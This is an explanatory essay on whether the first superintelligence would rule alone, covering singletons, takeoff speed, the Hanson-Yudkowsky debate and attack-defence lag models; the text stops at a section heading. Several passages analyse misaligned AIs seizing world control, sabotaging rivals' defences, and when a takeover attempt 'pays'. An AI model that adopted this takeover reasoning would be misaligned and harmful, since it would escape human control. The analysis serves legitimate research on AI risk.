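# Would the First Superintelligence Rule Alone? Singletons, Rival AIs and the Circularity Objection

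## The claim that the first superintelligence would rule alone

A singleton is a world order in which one decision-making agency stands at the highest level and no other power can threaten it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the word this sense in *What is a Singleton?* (2005). No singleton has ever existed on Earth, but many writers on artificial intelligence (AI) think one is likely. They expect that the first project to build a superintelligence (an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest) could pull so far ahead that nobody would ever catch up, and could then govern the world alone.

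The idea grew out of older speculation about machines that improve themselves. Pimpale recounts in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* that the statistician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. A machine more intelligent than people would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a still better one, and the cycle could repeat. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge popularised the idea in the 1990s, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early advocate of AI safety, added that the process might take only days or hours. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) worked out what such a process would mean for the distribution of power. Ten years later Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, brought the idea into American policy debate with his widely read essay series *Situational Awareness*. In one of the essays, *The Free World Must Prevail*, he wrote that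 superintelligence will confer a decisive economic and military advantage, and that the free world's survival is at stake in the race with China.

### What counts as a singleton

Under Bostrom's definition, a singleton can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. The definition doesn't specify who or what holds these powers. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine strong enough that no other entity could threaten it or thwart its plans could all qualify.

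Some of the forms of singleton that Bostrom describes have no ruler. If every sufficiently advanced culture came to hold the same basic values, he would count them together as one agency in a broad sense. He also imagines a moral code that requires its followers to favor one another. Once enough agents accept such a code and can check who keeps it, outsiders gain by joining, and the code may spread until everyone follows it. If it then prescribes enough to coordinate world society, the result is a singleton.

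A singleton also doesn't have to be intrusive or uniform. It could contain a huge variety of agents pursuing their own goals, as a liberal democracy does, and a machine singleton might only guarantee security, almost unnoticed in daily life. World government is therefore only one type of singleton, and a government of the whole Earth would not be one if there were independent space colonies within reach. Bostrom thinks all types of singleton share the ability to solve global coordination problems, in which everyone would do better if all held back but each party has reason to press on. In *Superintelligence* he makes this ability the defining characteristic of a singleton.

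A commercial monopoly is much weaker than a singleton, because a monopolist controls a market but remains subject to somebody else's laws. Bostrom notes that a leading AI project might face expropriation, taxation or a break-up under anti-monopoly regulation, and a project that others can break up is not a singleton. He also notes that China kept a monopoly on silk production for over two thousand years. The Romans paid high prices for imported silk, but this did not put them under Chinese rule. Similarly, Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, a guide to Bostrom's fifth chapter, points out that a company might sell versions of its AI to many organisations, each modified for the buyer's goals. In some sense that company's AI would have taken over the world, but the systems would be acting on behalf of much of society.

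A state that leads all others by a wide margin is still not a singleton. In *Unrest Assured* (2011), the political scientist Nuno Monteiro describes the United States after the Cold War as the world's only great power, with close to half of all military spending. Other states still had significant freedom of action. Eight of them, including Russia, China, Israel and North Korea, had nuclear weapons and could deter the United States. Monteiro reserves the word "hegemon" for a state that controls the external behaviour of all others. A singleton would need more than that, since it must also be secure against internal threats.

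Writers on AI use "unipolar" differently from scholars of international relations. Monteiro and others in that field call the post-Cold War world unipolar, although it is full of independent states with armies of their own. *The Polarity Problem*, by the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, uses "unipolar" for a future shaped by a single superintelligence and "multipolar" for one shaped by several that cooperate or compete.

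Bostrom's "singleton hypothesis" is the claim that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form a singleton. He calls it an open question but thinks it more likely true than not. One of his reasons is that human beings have moved from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and now international organisations, a trend that points to a single order if it continues. Better surveillance and reliable lie detection might help a singleton form, though wider use of cryptography could make strongly centralised control harder. A catastrophe might also build support for unification, as the two world wars led to the League of Nations and the United Nations.

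The singleton hypothesis is much broader than the claim about the first superintelligence. It sets no date and allows any route to a singleton, including a treaty among equals. A decisive lead in AI is one such route, so someone who rejects it could still accept the hypothesis.

### Why the number of rulers matters

Bostrom writes that a singleton could be good, bad or neutral. The case for a good one is that it could solve problems that many independent powers may be unable to solve. Arms races are costly even when they do not end in war, and with future weapons they could end in extinction. Without a singleton, a race to colonise space might burn up resources that all could have shared, as a model by the economist Robin Hanson predicts. Competition among many agents may also drive evolution towards dystopian results, because the traits that win may not be worth having; a singleton could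 deliberately change which traits selection favours. The last problem is extreme inequality, where one state, elite or individual gains a decisive technological lead and uses it to harm everyone else or take enormous resources. This might itself produce a singleton, but Bostrom argues that one created beforehand could have shared the benefits more fairly.

The chief danger is that the singleton turns out bad. When a state turns bad, other states limit the damage. A country that adopts a ruinous economic system may lose ground to its competitors or be invaded. Some of its people can emigrate, foreign technology filters in, and more successful societies offer a model for reform. None of these correctives would work on a bad singleton, and if it failed, a whole civilisation would fail with it. Bostrom adds the cost of the extra layers of bureaucracy that some types of singleton would need, and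 the risks of the transition, especially if one nation tried to impose a singleton by force on others that still had significant power. He also notes that trying to prevent a singleton could be costly and risky in some situations.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively favour having many superintelligences over having one. In their example, each new system has a ten per cent chance of having values aligned with humanity's. If one system defeats all others, humanity has a ten per cent chance of a friendly ruler. If a large population of systems survives, about a tenth of them will be on humanity's side, and people might keep some influence through coalitions, as small states do. The comparison depends on how the systems treat one another. Humanity could become a civilian casualty of a long war among superintelligences, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein concede that if such conflict were likely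 enough, a single superintelligence might be safer.

### Takeoff and lead time

Whether one project could get far enough ahead depends on the length of takeoff and the leader's lead time. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Lead time is how long after the leader reaches a level of capability the next project reaches it.

A takeoff could be short because of recursive self-improvement: AI does the research that makes its successors more capable, and the successors do that research better. Bostrom expresses the growth of a system's intelligence, I, as a ratio:

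dI/dt = O / R

Here O is "optimisation power", roughly the amount of capable effort that goes into improving the system, and R is "recalcitrance", the system's resistance to improvement. The effort comes from the system itself, the project that runs it and the rest of the world. At first the system supplies very little. Bostrom uses "crossover" for the point at which the system supplies more than the other two combined. Beyond it, each gain in the system's ability adds substantially to the effort behind the next gain.

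Bostrom offers two simple illustrations. In the first, recalcitrance stays constant and the AI does all the work on itself, so its intelligence grows exponentially. In the second, a system doubles in capability every eighteen months under roughly constant outside effort, which implies that recalcitrance is falling as the system improves. If recalcitrance keeps falling in the same way after the crossover, the next doubling takes seven and a half months, and the system is a thousand times as capable within about eighteen months of the crossover. The real shape of the recalcitrance curve is unknown, and growth would slow as the system neared physical limits, if not before.

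In chapter 5 of the book, Bostrom compares the length of the takeoff with the gap between projects. If the takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before any other begins. If it lasts many years or decades, several projects could go through it at the same time, perhaps without any of them ever being overwhelmingly ahead. A takeoff of moderate speed could produce either outcome. To estimate how large the gap might be, he looks at six technologies over which the Cold War superpowers competed, including the fission bomb and satellite launches. The runner-up followed the leader by between about one month and about five years, which is longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one.

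But two projects can be in takeoff at the same time and still finish far apart. Bostrom's example is a takeoff that lasts one year, with one project six months ahead of the next. Suppose a system takes nine months to go from human level to the crossover, and three more to reach strong superintelligence. The leader then finishes in month twelve, while the follower, which started in month six, does not reach the crossover until month fifteen. Bostrom compares the leader to a cyclist who has reached the top of a steep hill and accelerates down the other side while the cyclist behind is still climbing.

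The example works because a lead in time and a lead in capability are different quantities. If two projects follow the same growth path six months apart, and capability doubles every eighteen months, the leader is about 1.26 times as capable as the follower. If capability doubles every month, the same six-month lead makes the leader 64 times as capable. If growth keeps accelerating, the ratio of their capabilities rises as both projects advance.

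Lead time can also change. Bostrom argues that imitation slows the leader and helps those behind, but he doubts that this effect always grows with the gap. A follower that has dropped too far back may not understand the leader's advances or have the equipment to use them, and a sufficiently dominant leader might stop its secrets leaking or sabotage its competitors. He also thinks an AI system could grow and keep secrets more easily than a human organisation, whose employees have their own interests and sometimes sell what they know. The parts of an AI system need not have such interests.

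Bostrom says an actor has a decisive strategic advantage when its lead in technology and other respects is large enough for it to take control of the whole world. How large the lead must be depends on the opposition. *Decisive strategic advantage*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, says that a technology able to dominate the world of the year 1000 might not be enough today, and that dominating the world may be much harder than destroying it. Pimpale proposes a more testable definition, under which an actor has the advantage if it can, alone, halt everyone else's development of stronger technology while continuing its own. Pimpale also requires a plausible political will to do so, arguing that a weapon its owner would never use can hardly be decisive. Bostrom treats having the advantage and being willing to use it as separate matters,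 which makes the argument easier to examine.

### The argument in five premises

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give a short version of the argument, which they call a natural first thought. An AI that seeks power and has enough of it to shape the future will use that power to keep other systems from gaining as much. If those systems are not yet established enough to defend themselves, one superintelligence will remain. The full argument needs five premises.

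1. One project arrives first. Some project reaches superintelligence before any other, and what it has built acts as a unit. As Grace notes, the copies of an AI could together be far more capable than humanity and still give nobody a decisive advantage, if different parties controlled them.

2. Its lead widens, or at least holds. The lead that matters is the lead in capability, and it has to survive imitation, espionage and the extra effort of rivals who see that they are behind.

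3. The lead suffices to stop every rival. "Every" includes rivals who join forces, and rivals who are weaker but could still do the leader unacceptable harm. Being the strongest is not enough.

4. The leader would use its advantage. Human organisations have had reasons to hold back, and Bostrom thinks that several of them would restrain an AI less.

5. The result lasts. Hoffman, in *Paths to singleton*, an essay that maps the possible outcomes of a takeoff, considers it overwhelmingly likely that a singleton would endure once established. Bostrom is more cautious and writes that a singleton might be perpetually stable, if surveillance and other security technologies let it prevent internal challenges.

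The conclusion needs all five premises, so somebody who gives each a probability of 80 per cent, assuming the ones before it, should give the conclusion about 33 per cent. The outcome also depends on which premise fails. If rivals catch up during the takeoff, several superintelligences coexist. If the leader keeps its lead but cannot disarm everyone, it becomes a dominant power that must still bargain, much like Monteiro's United States. A leader that declines to use its advantage leaves room for others to emerge later, and a singleton that decays is replaced by some new order.

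Most of the dispute is about whether the leader's advantage would grow and whether it would be enough against every rival. Together these make up the first-mover assumption, that whoever reaches superintelligence first can keep all others from catching up. Critics object that this assumption presupposes the absence of capable rivals, which is what the argument should prove. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, an online essay, makes a related objection about the speed of the takeoff. It argues that Bostrom's reasons for expecting a fast takeoff are plausible or relevant only if the takeoff is already fast.

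## Whether the argument assumes what it sets out to prove

An argument is circular when one of its premises has no support apart from the conclusion. Such an argument may be valid, and its conclusion may be true, but it gives someone who doubts the conclusion no reason to accept it. The circularity objection applies this test to the claim that no other AI could resist the first superintelligence. If a premise is believable only to someone who already expects there to be no capable rivals, the argument has not shown that there will be none.

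The objection is only to the reasons people give for expecting the first superintelligence to rule alone. It doesn't imply that several superintelligences will coexist, or that a leader who tried to take over would fail. Better reasons would answer it, but how good they have to be depends on where the circularity lies, and it could lie in at least three places.

### Victory, motive and speed

The simplest circular version of the argument is that the first AI prevails because no one can resist it, and no one can resist it because it has prevailed. Few people would write this down, but the usual vocabulary makes the mistake easy to make. To say that the first superintelligence will have a "decisive strategic advantage" is to say, by definition, that it could dominate everyone, so the phrase can summarise that conclusion but not support it. Supporting it requires describing the lead in other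 terms, such as months, computing power or weapons, and then showing that a lead of that size would be enough.

The same fault can be spread across a long scenario. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, criticizes *AI 2027*, a detailed forecast by the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and several colleagues. Buterin objects that the scenario's leading AI rapidly gains enormous economic and destructive powers while everyone else's capabilities stay roughly where they were. He argues that if the strongest AI can turn forests and fields into factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fill buildings with sensors, lamps and filters to protect against a biological attack. Buterin is objecting to an inconsistency, because he thinks the static defenders don't fit the technical progress the scenario forecasts. But if the rivals in a scenario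 lose because the writer kept their abilities fixed, the scenario is also no evidence that real rivals would lose.

Arguments about the leader's motives can also be circular. Some hold that a powerful AI would take over because that is the best way to get what it wants. But seizing control is the best choice only if the attempt is likely enough to succeed, which is the point at issue. Wu (2022), in *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, a student dissertation that goes through Bostrom's arguments one by one, is careful to separate an AI's motives from its chances of success. Wu accepts Bostrom's view that an AI with a decisive advantage would be less inhibited than a human organisation. That makes the AI more likely to use such an advantage, but no more likely to have one.

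The last circular argument concerns speed. Hoffman writes that only the fastest feasible path to a singleton matters, because an established singleton would have both the incentive and the ability to suppress any similarly powerful agent. This is a reasonable way to rank paths, since a singleton would prevent the slower ones from being completed. But it can't show that a singleton will exist, because the power to stop everyone belongs to a singleton already in place, and the fastest project has to acquire that power while others are still at work.

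The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt made a related point in a comment on the essay. He said that slower paths still matter if a fast path is feasible but nobody takes it, or somebody blocks it. Hoffman agreed that the argument had relied too heavily on the word "feasible" and narrowed the claim. In the narrower version, with the same starting resources, a slower path can be ignored until something impedes the faster one. The essay lists many possible impediments. Rivals could spy on the leading project, hire away its researchers, sabotage it, or join forces to suppress it. If they closed off the fastest path, a slower one that was harder to detect might become the one that mattered. Because the fastest path depends partly on what rivals do, an argument that leaves them out can't determine which path is fastest.

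### The exchange of November 2008

Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about most of this in blog posts in late 2008, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). ("Foom" is their word for an AI improving itself very rapidly.) Hanson began on 12 November with an imaginary company, UberTool, which plans to improve a set of tools that help to improve one another, and to keep the gains to itself until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. He asked what it would take to convince an investor that the company had even a tiny chance of succeeding.

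The nearest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart's team, which set out in the 1960s to build computer tools that would help it build better ones. In 1968 it showed an audience of a thousand the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Within a few years Engelbart had lost most of his funding and the team had dispersed. Hanson thought that even seeing modern software would not have helped Engelbart much, because effective tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. He asked why a small AI project should do better. One failure doesn't prove that the plan could never work. Yudkowsky replied that computers had not improved the team's thinking enough for the gains to compound.

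On 27 November Yudkowsky described a race in which a small lead grows rapidly. Several states are trying to produce working brain emulations, which are software copies of human minds, with extremely powerful computers already available. One state succeeds a day before the rest. Its emulated researchers run at ten thousand times human speed, so they do about a year's work in an hour, and they use it to raise their speed tenfold. In the next hour they do about ten years' work. Yudkowsky didn't think this future likely, but used it to illustrate his claim that races become less stable as a technology takes over more of its own supply chain and research. A laboratory result that improves today's computers by half has no effect until new factories are built. If emulations could apply such a result to themselves at once, a lead of fifty minutes might amount to a year of research.

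The same day, Hanson posted part of an older essay arguing that people who imagine the future tend to give small groups unrealistic independence. A local takeover needs an area of technology in which progress depends only on advances within that area, and a small group must be able to keep producing those advances at will. Progress in that area alone must also be enough to let the group take over the world. Neither condition mentions who wins, so Hanson had stated the disputed premise in a form that could be tested against evidence.

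In a post on 29 November called "Total Tech Wars", Hanson argued that technology races can be self-fulfilling. Every new technology benefits some people more than others, so people can describe any of them as a contest, and any contest as a total war in which the other side will accept only complete victory and cooperation is pointless. Hanson wrote that a total war exists exactly when any substantial group believes it does. Brain emulation would be a very large change from which some could win a great deal, but the same is true of other technologies, and most winners in a society with peace and property rights don't use their gains to destroy the losers. When Yudkowsky replied in the comments, Hanson answered that anything can look winner-take-all if people expect others to see it that way. Someone who thinks AI is more winner-take-all than other technologies therefore needs an argument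 that rests on more than this expectation.

Yudkowsky answered by imagining an AI that is indifferent to human welfare and has just gained a decisive first-mover advantage. It can share its technology and trade, which is worth 10 units to it, or take over the universe, which is worth 1,000. He expected it to take over. He then asked whether Hanson agreed that such an AI would do so if it had nanotechnology and no one else did. Both scenarios assume that the AI has no effective rivals, the first with the word "decisive" and the second with "no one else". Yudkowsky stated these assumptions openly, so he was not arguing in a circle. But his payoffs can support only a claim about what a leader would do with an advantage it already has. Hanson granted that an AI that saw itself in a total war would fight, and remarked that Yudkowsky had not yet defined "unfriendly".

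In the same thread, Yudkowsky distinguished three types of what he called the technological landscape. In a smooth landscape, nobody can take everything, even if the participants share nothing. In a steep one, the outcome depends on sharing. If everyone keeps their advances secret, one participant pulls ahead through compound growth and dominates the rest. If they trade advances, even the leader contributes only a small fraction of the total and can't break away. In a landscape with cliffs, the next discovery could let one participant take over even if everyone had shared everything until then. A participant could also leave the sharing agreement, work alone, and still take over.

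Yudkowsky claimed that self-fulfilling prophecies are possible only in the steep regime, where fear of a single winner can persuade people to stop sharing advances and so produce one. Hoarding advances doesn't help in the smooth regime, whatever people believe, and sharing them doesn't help in the regime with cliffs. He thought that nanotechnology probably belonged in the steep regime and AI in the one with cliffs.

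If AI really belongs where Yudkowsky put it, this answers Hanson's point about who could end up in charge, but not his point about war. People who wrongly believe they are near a cliff can still arm, hoard and attack, even though none of them will end up ruling the world. Hanson made this point a day later with the example of a man who means to step on an ant, and who is in serious trouble if he has badly underestimated what the ant can do in return. Hanson wrote that in a world where AIs could not easily take over, projects that announced a plan to do so might needlessly cause a harmful conflict.

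Yudkowsky's next post, on 30 November, defined a winner-take-all technology as one in which, other things being equal, some local entity tends to end up with the option of becoming a singleton. A looser definition would make the conclusion too easy to reach. In the discussion under the original post, *Singletons Rule OK*, one reader suggested that neighbours could unite to punish an atrocity. Another replied that a shared moral code with the means to defend itself is one of Bostrom's examples of a singleton. The first reader answered that if the word is that broad, we already live in one. Yudkowsky's definition requires a particular entity that could take control, and the claim that one will emerge could turn out to be false.

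At the end of November, Hanson and Yudkowsky still disagreed about how fast an AI could improve. Hanson found it hardest to believe that an AI could double its abilities in about an hour, far out of proportion to earlier rates of growth. He said the key issues arose because this timescale was so much shorter than the leads teams have over each other and the time they need to react. By his own account, then, a fast enough takeoff would establish much of Yudkowsky's case.

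### The payoffs with rivals added

Yudkowsky's numbers also show what a leader would do when rivals may be able to resist. Let p be the probability that an attempt at takeover succeeds, and F the payoff if it fails. Trade brings 10 for certain. The attempt has an expected payoff of 1,000p + F(1 − p), so it beats trade when

p > (10 − F) / (1,000 − F)

If failure brings no loss, F is 0 and the attempt is worth making above a 1 per cent chance of success. If failure brings a loss as large as the gain from success, F is −1,000 and the attempt is worth making only above 50.5 per cent.

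| Payoff if the attempt fails | Chance of success above which the attempt pays |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| −10 | 2% |
| −100 | 10% |
| −1,000 | 50.5% |
| −10,000 | 91% |

The prize is a hundred times the gains from trade in every row, so its size alone does not determine what the leader does. The decision also depends heavily on how badly rivals could hurt the leader after a failed attack. The assumption that they couldn't hurt it at all is itself a strong one, because it requires rivals who can't retaliate or who never find out who attacked them.

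The calculation also shows that the objection about motive is not quite right, because a leader could have reason to attack even when it would probably fail. If failure would do it little harm, a leader with a 5 per cent chance of success should make the attempt. We can therefore expect a leader with a strong motive to take over to try, but we can infer almost nothing from that motive about how often such attempts would succeed.

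More rivals lower p. If a leader must overcome every rival and has an independent 90 per cent chance against each, its chance of overall success is 53 per cent against six rivals and 48 per cent against seven. With failure at −1,000, it should attack if it faces six rivals and trade if it faces seven. Assuming independence overstates the leader's chance if rivals help each other, and may understate it if they all run on the same flawed software and could fall together.

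Rivals can also make an attack more attractive, because they make it dangerous to wait. Suppose that a leader who chooses trade faces a 20 per cent risk that somebody else later takes over, in which case it would lose 1,000. Trade is then worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 1,000, or −192, and the leader should attack if its chance of success is above about 40 per cent, rather than 50.5 per cent. If the risk is one half, the threshold falls to about 25 per cent. This is Hanson's self-fulfilling prophecy, derived from Yudkowsky's own figures. The leader's strength is the same in each case, and only its beliefs about the others have changed. But fear leads to more takeover attempts without raising p, the chance that any one of them succeeds.

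### How the argument can avoid the circle

A first-mover argument may claim only that if one project gains ability faster than the others can follow or respond, it will be able to rule alone. This conditional claim is not circular. To conclude that a singleton will arise, its defenders must also give reasons to believe that some project will gain ability that fast, and those reasons can't assume that the project wins. Such reasons are possible in principle, because somebody could estimate the length of a takeoff, the gap between two projects and the time it takes to build a defence without knowing who would win.

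Many arguments for a single AI begin from recursive self-improvement. The forum comment *Why is the assumption of a unilateral AI unlikely?* observes that all the arguments for the "single" part seem to rely on an intelligence explosion. *God Hates Singletons*, a Palladium magazine essay that rejects the singleton hypothesis, finds that the hypothesis assumes both that AI will improve itself recursively and that imbalances of power reinforce themselves. An explosion would yield at least one vastly capable agent, and perhaps many. The step from "at least one" to "exactly one" rests on the second assumption, which is much closer to the conclusion and so needs its own support.

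In a comment on his post of 27 November, Yudkowsky gave reasons why one AI project might get far ahead of the others. He argued that AI can work on its own design more directly than other technologies can, and that there may be computing power nobody yet knows how to use, so a better program could advance very suddenly. He expected AI to depend more on insights than nanotechnology does, which would leave wider gaps between projects. He also expected AIs with different architectures to find it hard to trade improvements.

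None of these reasons presupposes that the leader wins, so together they answer the charge of circularity. They could still be wrong, and the one about architectures is much less convincing now. Abram Demski, a researcher, remarked in the 2025 discussion of Buterin's essay (Kokotajlo 2025, *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*) that even hundreds or thousands of top AI companies would all train their systems with similar methods and data. Similar systems should be able to use one another's advances more easily, which weakens one of Yudkowsky's grounds for expecting a cliff. Demski himself drew a different lesson, that systems so alike might all go wrong in the same way.

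In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2022) accepts for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but disputes the case for very fast growth after that. Bostrom's illustration of ever-shorter doublings requires growth that approaches infinity at a fixed date. Thorstad thinks such a strong claim needs equally strong evidence, and he finds the case for it weak.

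One of Thorstad's reasons is that good ideas become harder to find. The number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research fell from over forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. He also points to bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of an algorithm can run faster and the remaining tenth can't, the whole can become at most ten times as fast.

These are good reasons to doubt that growth will accelerate without limit, but weaker reasons to doubt that one project could gain a decisive lead. The leader might need only a few fast doublings that nobody else can match, and Thorstad allows that declining research productivity may not be a severe threat to gains "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. Fast growth would not guarantee a decisive lead either, since several projects could grow fast together. Thorstad wrote in 2022, when AI systems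 did much less AI research than they do today. Researchers can now measure how much these systems speed up that research.

Kokotajlo avoids the circularity in another way, by explaining why the rivals are gone. He supposes that the first superintelligences are misaligned and use a modest lead to prevent competitors from arising, either through a politically arranged merger or by driving other companies out of business with better products. Neither requires the ability to conquer the world. By the time anything like a conflict begins, the only ones left to build the defences that Buterin describes are the AIs that want those defences to fail. This answers the charge that *AI 2027* merely assumes the rivals make no progress, because it gives a cause for their weakness that comes before the takeover.

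The argument still depends on how large a lead the first superintelligence would need. Kokotajlo agrees with Buterin that a rival with a friendly superintelligence could foil any particular method of attack. But he fears that defenders six months behind would still lose, because the stronger AI might think of a strategy they had missed or sabotage their countermeasures. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier during the intelligence explosion, though he expects making an AI safe to set a company back by more than that. Tom Davidson, another researcher in the discussion, thought a six-month delay seemed fine, because both a takeover and a broad change in physical infrastructure would take years. Kokotajlo and Davidson disagree about the size of the lead needed, but neither assumes the outcome in defending his figure.

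### The same fault in arguments for many AIs

People who expect several superintelligences can also assume what they need to prove. If a writer starts with several AIs of similar power and concludes that none can dominate the rest, the conclusion follows only because the writer has assumed that none pulled ahead.

One part of Wu's dissertation assumes what it sets out to prove. Wu defines multi-AI competition as a situation in which no system can destroy or control the others. Wu then asks whether a scientific breakthrough could give one AI control of the world, both while humans are still in charge and once "a multi-AI competition situation is already in place". In the later period, Wu argues, competitors would have time to make similar breakthroughs from the same scientific knowledge. Perhaps they would, but the later period has competitors only because Wu defined it that way. Wu also argues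 that an advantage everyone shares is not decisive. That is true by definition, and it leaves open whether everyone would share the advantage.

More careful advocates of a multipolar world state the assumption openly. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Buterin described a worst case in which progress comes in sudden steps. Whoever made the first great leap, perhaps nanotechnology or a hundredfold gain in computing, could use it to find all the other improvements before anyone else did. He asked whether competitors would really stay roughly level in such a race. Yudkowsky's landscape with cliffs describes the same kind of progress, though Buterin hopes it will be smoother. Demski objected that the defences in Buterin's reply to *AI 2027* make sense only in a much more multipolar future than the scenario projects. In his view, the best AIs in the scenario are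 allied with one another, so they could simply fail to produce whatever defence would stop them.

Beren Millidge's essay *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) describes a possible future in which many AIs compete and cooperate in a relatively stable balance, perhaps multiplying until they use all the available energy. The essay presents this as one possibility, which needs no proof, but a claim that the balance will arise or that it will last would need proof. The fact that the world has many powers today isn't enough, because proponents of the first-mover argument already accept it and argue that a new technology will change it.

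Even if someone showed convincingly that the usual argument for a singleton is circular, neither side would be right by default. The probability of a singleton would still depend on the remaining evidence.

### Evidence that would break the circle

Evidence can resolve the circularity only if both sides would accept it before knowing which side it supported. Hanson and Yudkowsky found some common ground of this kind. On 16 November 2008 Hanson listed features of a competition that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest. The gap tends to be wider if past wins help to secure new ones, if quality depends on a few crucial choices rather than many small ones, or if a resource is easy to grab and defend. It tends to be narrower if information leaks, if competitors share standards and buy from one another, or if there are more of them, though a larger field also lifts the best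 further above the average. Yudkowsky agreed with every item after Hanson reworded a sentence. He added the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work, and said he focused mostly on that. Somebody could look up or measure each of these features in an industry.

The most direct evidence would compare the length of the takeoff, the gap between projects, and the time the other projects need to react. Bostrom compares the first two. Formal models of attack, defence and lag make the comparison exact.

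Those durations would still not show how much a given lead in ability is worth. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper that questions the case for a national race, imagines AI advancing through numbered capability levels. Supporters of racing seem to expect some level at which an AI has a decisive advantage over everyone with weaker AI, including those just one level below. The paper replies that no such level is obvious, and that a leader may need to be several levels ahead. Trials could test this on a small scale by having each generation of systems attack networks defended by the previous one. If each generation had only a modest advantage over the last, a decisive level would look less likely, though a higher level could still break the pattern. A generation that easily overcame the defences would be the first real sign that such a level exists.

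A lead of several levels would also have to stay private. *Against racing to AGI* cites research finding that, at current levels of cybersecurity, AI developers can't prevent determined states from stealing their models. A competitor that steals a model starts from the leader's position, if it also has the skill to use and improve the model. Successful thefts, quick imitation and independent discovery of the same methods would be evidence against a lasting lead. If rivals with ample money and talent kept failing to copy the leader, that would be evidence for one.

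Rivals need not equal the leader to stop it. Wu argues that they need only find a counter to its attempt at domination, which usually takes less time than acquiring the power to dominate. Wu gives little evidence that this is usually true, and it may vary by weapon. The hardest case for a would-be ruler is a state with nuclear weapons. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which examines race models that treat superintelligence as a decisive military advantage for states, notes that advantage is always relative. To be decisive, a superintelligence would have to undermine a nuclear power's ability to make credible threats of retaliation. Whether it could do so depends on submarines, missiles, sensors and command systems, and military specialists can examine that question without first deciding who wins.

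Hidden rivals are harder to examine. Wu points out that if a small team or one person could build an AI capable of improving itself, there might be many such projects, some of them secret from the start, and the leader could hardly disable a competitor it didn't know existed. Hidden rivals would affect the leader's chance of success as much as open ones, but a survey of known laboratories would miss them. Investigators can still estimate how much computing power and skill such a project would need, and how much of either somebody could gather unnoticed.

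## Models of attack, defence and lead time

*The Polarity Problem*, a draft paper by Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, includes the rivals from the start. Its lag-attack-defence model converts every advantage an AI might have, such as intelligence or computing power, into a length of time. The outcome depends on whether the leader finishes an attack before its rival finishes a defence.

### Two AIs and three durations

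The simplest version of the model has two power-seeking AIs, a leader and a laggard. Each goes through a takeoff, defined more narrowly than Bostrom's, which ends when the AI is pursuing its goals on its own and can plan and carry out an attack or a defence. This may happen before it is superintelligent. The lag is the time between the starts of the two takeoffs. An attack permanently disables any rival that has no defence in place, and a completed defence stops every attack.

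Counting from the start of the leader's takeoff, its attack is ready after

takeoff time + attack time

and the laggard's defence is ready after

lag + takeoff time + defence time

Takeoff time appears in both sums and cancels, so the leader wins when

attack time < lag + defence time

Otherwise the laggard's defence is ready first and both AIs survive. Two cases, in days, show how this works.

| | Attack time | Defence time | Lag | Lag plus defence time | Outcome |
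|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First case | 10 | 5 | 60 | 65 | One winner |
| Second case | 90 | 30 | 45 | 75 | Several survivors |

If takeoff lasts 100 days, the leader in the first case can attack on day 110, and its rival is not ready until day 165. In the second case, the defence is ready on day 175 and the attack on day 190. If the lag had been 61 days instead of 45, the attack would have been ready first.

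Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that the inequality favours the attacker. To survive, the laggard must prepare its defence in less time than the leader needs to prepare its attack, and the difference must be greater than the lag. If attack and defence take equally long to prepare, the leader wins even if the laggard is only an hour behind.

Takeoff time cancels, so its length does not affect the result. Bostrom and Pimpale expect a slow takeoff to make a decisive advantage less likely. Their view is compatible with the model if a fast takeoff shortens the leader's attack time, for instance by giving the leader technology that would otherwise be decades away. Takeoff time also cancels only if both takeoffs are equally long. If the leader in the first case spent an extra 60 days making its system safe before letting it act, its attack would be ready on day 170, five days after the laggard's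 defence.

### Where the figure of 0.92 comes from

Nobody knows the three durations, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein work with probabilities. The leader wins if either the lag or the defence time alone is longer than the attack time, so they can put a lower bound on the chance of a single winner by guessing the order of the three durations. They give the example of someone who expects the lag to last months and attack and defence to take days, with defence taking about half as long as attack.

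| Durations, longest first | Probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Lag, attack, defence | 0.70 | One winner |
| Lag, defence, attack | 0.20 | One winner |
| Defence, attack, lag | 0.01 | One winner |
| Defence, lag, attack | 0.01 | One winner |
| Attack, lag, defence | 0.04 | Depends on the sum |
| Attack, defence, lag | 0.04 | Depends on the sum |

The first four rows add up to 0.92. The true figure could be higher, because in the last two rows the leader still wins if lag and defence together exceed the attack time. The first two rows contribute 0.90, so anyone who thinks the runner-up is months behind and an attack takes days has already accepted nearly the whole conclusion.

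Other guesses give very different answers. In a second method, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein treat the durations as normally distributed. With averages of 15 for the lag, 30 for the attack time and 3 for the defence time, and standard deviations of 3, 3 and 1, the chance of a single winner is about 0.3 per cent. Tripling the standard deviations raises it to about 18 per cent.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue provisionally that an attack will probably take less time than either the defence or the lag. They base their claim about defence on cybersecurity research. They note that having more projects shortens the lag, while unpredictable jumps in capability could lengthen it.

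### Attacks that might fail

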